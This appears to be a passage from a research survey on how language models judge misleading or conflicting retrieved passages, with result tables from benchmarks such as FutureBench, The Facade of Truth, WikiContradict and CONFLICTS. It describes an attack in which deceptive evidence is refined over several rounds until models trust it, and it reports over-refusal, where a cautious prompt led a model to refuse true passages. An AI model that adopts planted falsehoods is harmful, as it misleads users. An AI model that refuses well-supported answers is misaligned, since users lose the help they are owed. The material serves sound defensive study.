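$$h - f \le \frac{1}{2}\sum_{d}\big|P_T(d) - P_F(d)\big|$$

Here $P_T(d)$ is the probability that a truthful passage has exactly the text $d$, and $P_F(d)$ is the same probability for a misleading passage. The right-hand side is 1 if no text could be both truthful and misleading, and 0 if the two kinds of passage are distributed identically. At 0, $h$ equals $f$, so any training that makes the model reject false passages more often makes it reject true ones just as often.

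The model can still learn how often passages are true. If 90% of them are, accepting every passage gives the right answer 90% of the time, and no other policy does better. But a model trained on data in which half the passages were false would have learned the wrong rate for such a service and would reject passages too often.

Real falsehoods usually conflict with something a model already knows. Even if it has never heard of a particular novelist, it can still reject a passage that says she died on the Moon. Its judgement is limited when a false passage fits everything else it knows.

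To tell a true passage from an equally plausible false one, the model needs a signal that is more likely to accompany the true one. An independent second report would provide this, as would a reliability label from someone who had checked the fact. Without such a signal, the model can say that it doesn't know, or give the answer and attribute it to the passage.

### FutureBench

In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested models on both sides of this limit. They took 3,629 questions about dated news events and had Gemini-3-Flash write three passages for each: one that supports the correct answer, one that supports a planted wrong answer and one that lacks the answer. The passages match in length and share a news style and a single author, so models can't use authorship to tell which passage supports the correct answer.

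The test includes 1,827 questions about events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the reported knowledge cutoffs of the five models tested on them. The other 1,802 questions are about events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs of all six models. A question about a recent event can still ask for a fact from before the cutoffs. One from April 2026 asks which office Justin Fairfax held in Virginia from 2018 to 2022. But without a passage, the models answered only 1.3% to 10.0% of the later questions correctly, so they knew few of the answers.

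The main prompt warned the models that the passage might be wrong and told them to give the answer they believed. "Repeated" in the table is the percentage of planted answers that a model gave after reading the false passage. "Correct" is the percentage of right answers after reading the true passage.

| Model | Earlier events, repeated | Earlier events, correct | Later events, repeated | Later events, correct |
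|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 | 77.4 | 93.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 82.9 | 88.8 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 82.1 | 84.2 | 94.1 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 86.9 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 85.8 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | – | 71.6 | 71.6 |

On the earlier events, GPT-5.1 gave the true passage's answer about 50 percentage points more often than the false passage's answer. On the later events, that gap disappeared. Only o4-mini still gave the true passage's answer more often, by less than 6 points, and it also answered the most questions correctly without a passage.

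Stored knowledge also helped within the earlier period. GPT-5.1 repeated 33.1% of planted answers when it could answer the question unaided and 76.4% when it couldn't.

The passages that lacked the answer were easier to handle. On the later events, GPT-5.1 declined to answer from 59.7% of them but repeated 92.0% of the planted answers. A careful reader can see, without knowing the subject, that a passage doesn't answer a question.

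Telling the models to check the passage but base their answers mainly on it did not overcome the limit. On the later events, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeated fewer of the planted answers (60.9%), but its accuracy with true passages fell to 56.0%. Of the 247 planted answers it stopped giving, it replaced 243 with a refusal and only four with the correct answer. On the earlier events, the same prompt raised the share of planted answers that o4-mini repeated from 33.9% to 87.0%.

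Telling the models to put their own knowledge first worked much better on the earlier events. All five models repeated fewer planted answers, while accuracy with true passages changed by less than a point. On the 902 most recent questions, this prompt reduced how often o4-mini repeated planted answers only from 82.3% to 75.2%, and its accuracy with true passages fell by 2.5 points.

Gemini-3-Flash both wrote the passages and graded the answers. No person reviewed the grades, though GPT-5.1 agreed with 92% of a sample. Lai and Huang compared prompts and did not fine-tune any model, but their passages would suit a test of a fine-tuned model. If that model resisted false passages about the earlier events but not the later ones, it would evidently be using its stored knowledge. If it seemed to resist both, the next check would be whether it had also begun to reject the true passages.

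### Evidence refined to deceive

Knowledge of a subject may not protect a model from evidence that has been refined to deceive. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write supporting evidence for false claims and revise it over several rounds. They then asked each model to rate each claim from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), and counted a score of 3 or less as correctly doubting it.

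One test used 250 pieces of real misinformation from 16 existing datasets, and another used 4,800 false claims that GPT-4.1 generated from news articles. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy on the real misinformation and on the hardest third of the generated claims.

| Evidence | Real misinformation | Hardest invented claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.960 | 0.953 |
| First draft | 0.940 | 0.990 |
| After one round of revision | 0.636 | 0.388 |
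| After two rounds | 0.588 | 0.294 |
| After three rounds | 0.572 | 0.256 |

GPT-5 could reject nearly all of these claims when it saw them alone. First drafts of the misleading evidence did little harm and even made it more sceptical of the invented claims, but a single revision made the evidence much more harmful. A model trained only on unrevised falsehoods could therefore do well when tested on more of them but fail against a more careful opponent. Two misinformation specialists, judging without a search engine, also gave 89.5% of the sampled evidence at least a middling score for credibility.

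Extended reasoning made the problem worse. On the hardest claims after three rounds, Qwen-turbo's average belief was 4.05 with reasoning and 3.36 without it. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models give too much weight to whether the evidence is coherent. The question called for a judgement "based on the provided evidence", which may have contributed, since a model that follows that instruction will rely less on its prior knowledge.

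Resistance also varied by subject. After three rounds, GPT-5's average belief in the hardest claims was 3.21 for health and 4.08 for sport. The researchers think safety training may have covered health more thoroughly. If so, the caution models learned there has not fully carried over to other subjects. However, GPT-5 also doubted the health claims more when it saw no evidence.

Their countermeasure, Deceptive Intent Shielding, uses a second model to read the claim and the evidence, explain how the evidence might change people's beliefs, and put a warning before the evidence. The main model then reads the warning and the evidence. The table shows average belief in the hardest claims after three rounds, where lower is better.

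| Main model | No warning | GPT-4.1 as analyst | GPT-5 as analyst | Qwen2.5-72B as analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.91 | 2.81 | 3.37 | 3.51 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 4.07 | 3.00 | 3.49 | 3.59 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.85 | 2.99 | 3.44 | 3.52 |
| Qwen-turbo | 4.05 | 2.71 | 3.36 | 3.45 |

The warnings helped every model, but those written by GPT-4.1, which had also written the evidence, helped most. Even the newer GPT-5 wrote less effective warnings. A defence may therefore look stronger than it is when the same model also writes the misleading evidence.

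A more serious doubt is that the warnings may not distinguish deceptive evidence from ordinary supporting evidence. The analyst is instructed to issue a warning if the evidence implies that the claim is true, but accurate evidence for a true claim implies this too. Every claim used to produce these scores was false, so a model that accepted no claims would have scored perfectly. Repeating the test with true claims would show how much sound evidence the warnings lead a model to reject.

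### Conflicts without one true side

Synthetic conflicts have a known liar. In real ones, the passages may come from equally good sources, and both may be partly right.

*WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) contains 253 cases drawn from contradictions that Wikipedia's editors had flagged. In one case, a passage says that three monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse and another says two. In another, one passage gives the number of survivors from the *Lusitania*, while the other gives only the figures needed to calculate it, 1,195 deaths among 1,959 people on board. Both passages in each case count as equally trustworthy, and a correct response has to report both answers and say that they conflict.

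The researchers graded five models from 2023 and 2024 by hand on 48 of the cases. With an ordinary prompt, the best model, Llama-3-70B, gave both answers without favouring either in 10.4% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 6.3%. Most responses gave just one answer or favoured one of the two. A prompt that drew attention to contradictions raised Llama-3-70B's score to 43.8%, but the improvement came mainly from explicit conflicts. When the model had to infer the contradiction, it scored only 17.6%.

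Training a model to choose the truthful passage would not help here. The text gives no reason to prefer two monks to three, so labelling either number as correct would reward the model for guessing or memorising.

Real web search results are more varied. The CONFLICTS dataset, from *DRAGged into Conflicts*, pairs 458 queries with real Google results. Annotators found some kind of disagreement or difference in the results for 297 queries, but only five involved misinformation. The researchers chose queries that were likely to produce conflicts, so these numbers don't show how common each kind is in ordinary searches. Still, a model trained only to reject misinformation would rarely need to do so on this dataset.

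One of the five false results also looks unlike the made-up falsehoods in most training sets. It gives 30 May 2017 as the release date of the fifth season of *Prison Break*, but the season began on 4 April and 30 May was the date of its last episode. The page appears to misuse a real date, which is an easy mistake for a person to make.

The researchers specified a suitable response for each kind of conflict and measured how often models gave it. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded the responses. For the middle column of figures, the model had to identify the kind of conflict before it answered.

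| Kind of conflict | Suitable response | Ordinary prompt | Kind identified by the model | Correct kind supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A direct answer | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Complementary information | Combine the partial answers | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Report the debate neutrally | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |
| Outdated information or misinformation | Give the current, correct answer | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |

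Identifying the kind of conflict doubled the score on matters of opinion but slightly lowered it where there was no conflict, a small false-alarm effect. The best classifier tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the kind correctly for 65.3% of queries, so better recognition could still bring large gains.

Yang and colleagues gathered 5,781 cases from ten existing datasets and used GPT-5 to help write conflicting evidence or add dates in about 30% of them. Conflicts caused by misinformation, faulty inference or change over time have one right answer. Those caused by differences of perspective, ambiguous names or differences in detail call for a balanced summary and make up just over half of the cases. For example, two doctors' diagnoses may both be right if one names a syndrome and the other names the germ that causes it.

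GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on misinformation (61.5%) and on change over time (68.0%), though it may have had an advantage because it was used to help build the dataset. No model reached 50% on faulty inference. Llama-3.1-8B scored 27.5% on misinformation, but some of its errors came from favouring whichever passage came first. When the researchers shifted its internal activations to even out the influence of the passages, its accuracy rose to 35.4% without any training. A low score on false evidence can therefore make a model seem worse at judging content than it is.

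The labels "truthful" and "misleading" do not fit many of these cases. Two passages that disagree about whether people are fundamentally good may each give a fair account of one view, and marking one as misleading would train the model to take sides. Both passages can also be accurate when a name is ambiguous, as with ConflictBank's two Anne Hathaways. When facts change, as with the Nobel announcements, the passage that supports the right answer in training may be misleading a year later.

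Training examples for these conflicts need a target that describes how the passages relate, such as an answer with a date or a summary of both views. Mishra and colleagues' traces already have this form, but very few of their training examples contained misinformation. Jin and colleagues trained only on conflicts with an invented wrong answer, so neither training set would prepare a model for both planted lies and honest disagreements.
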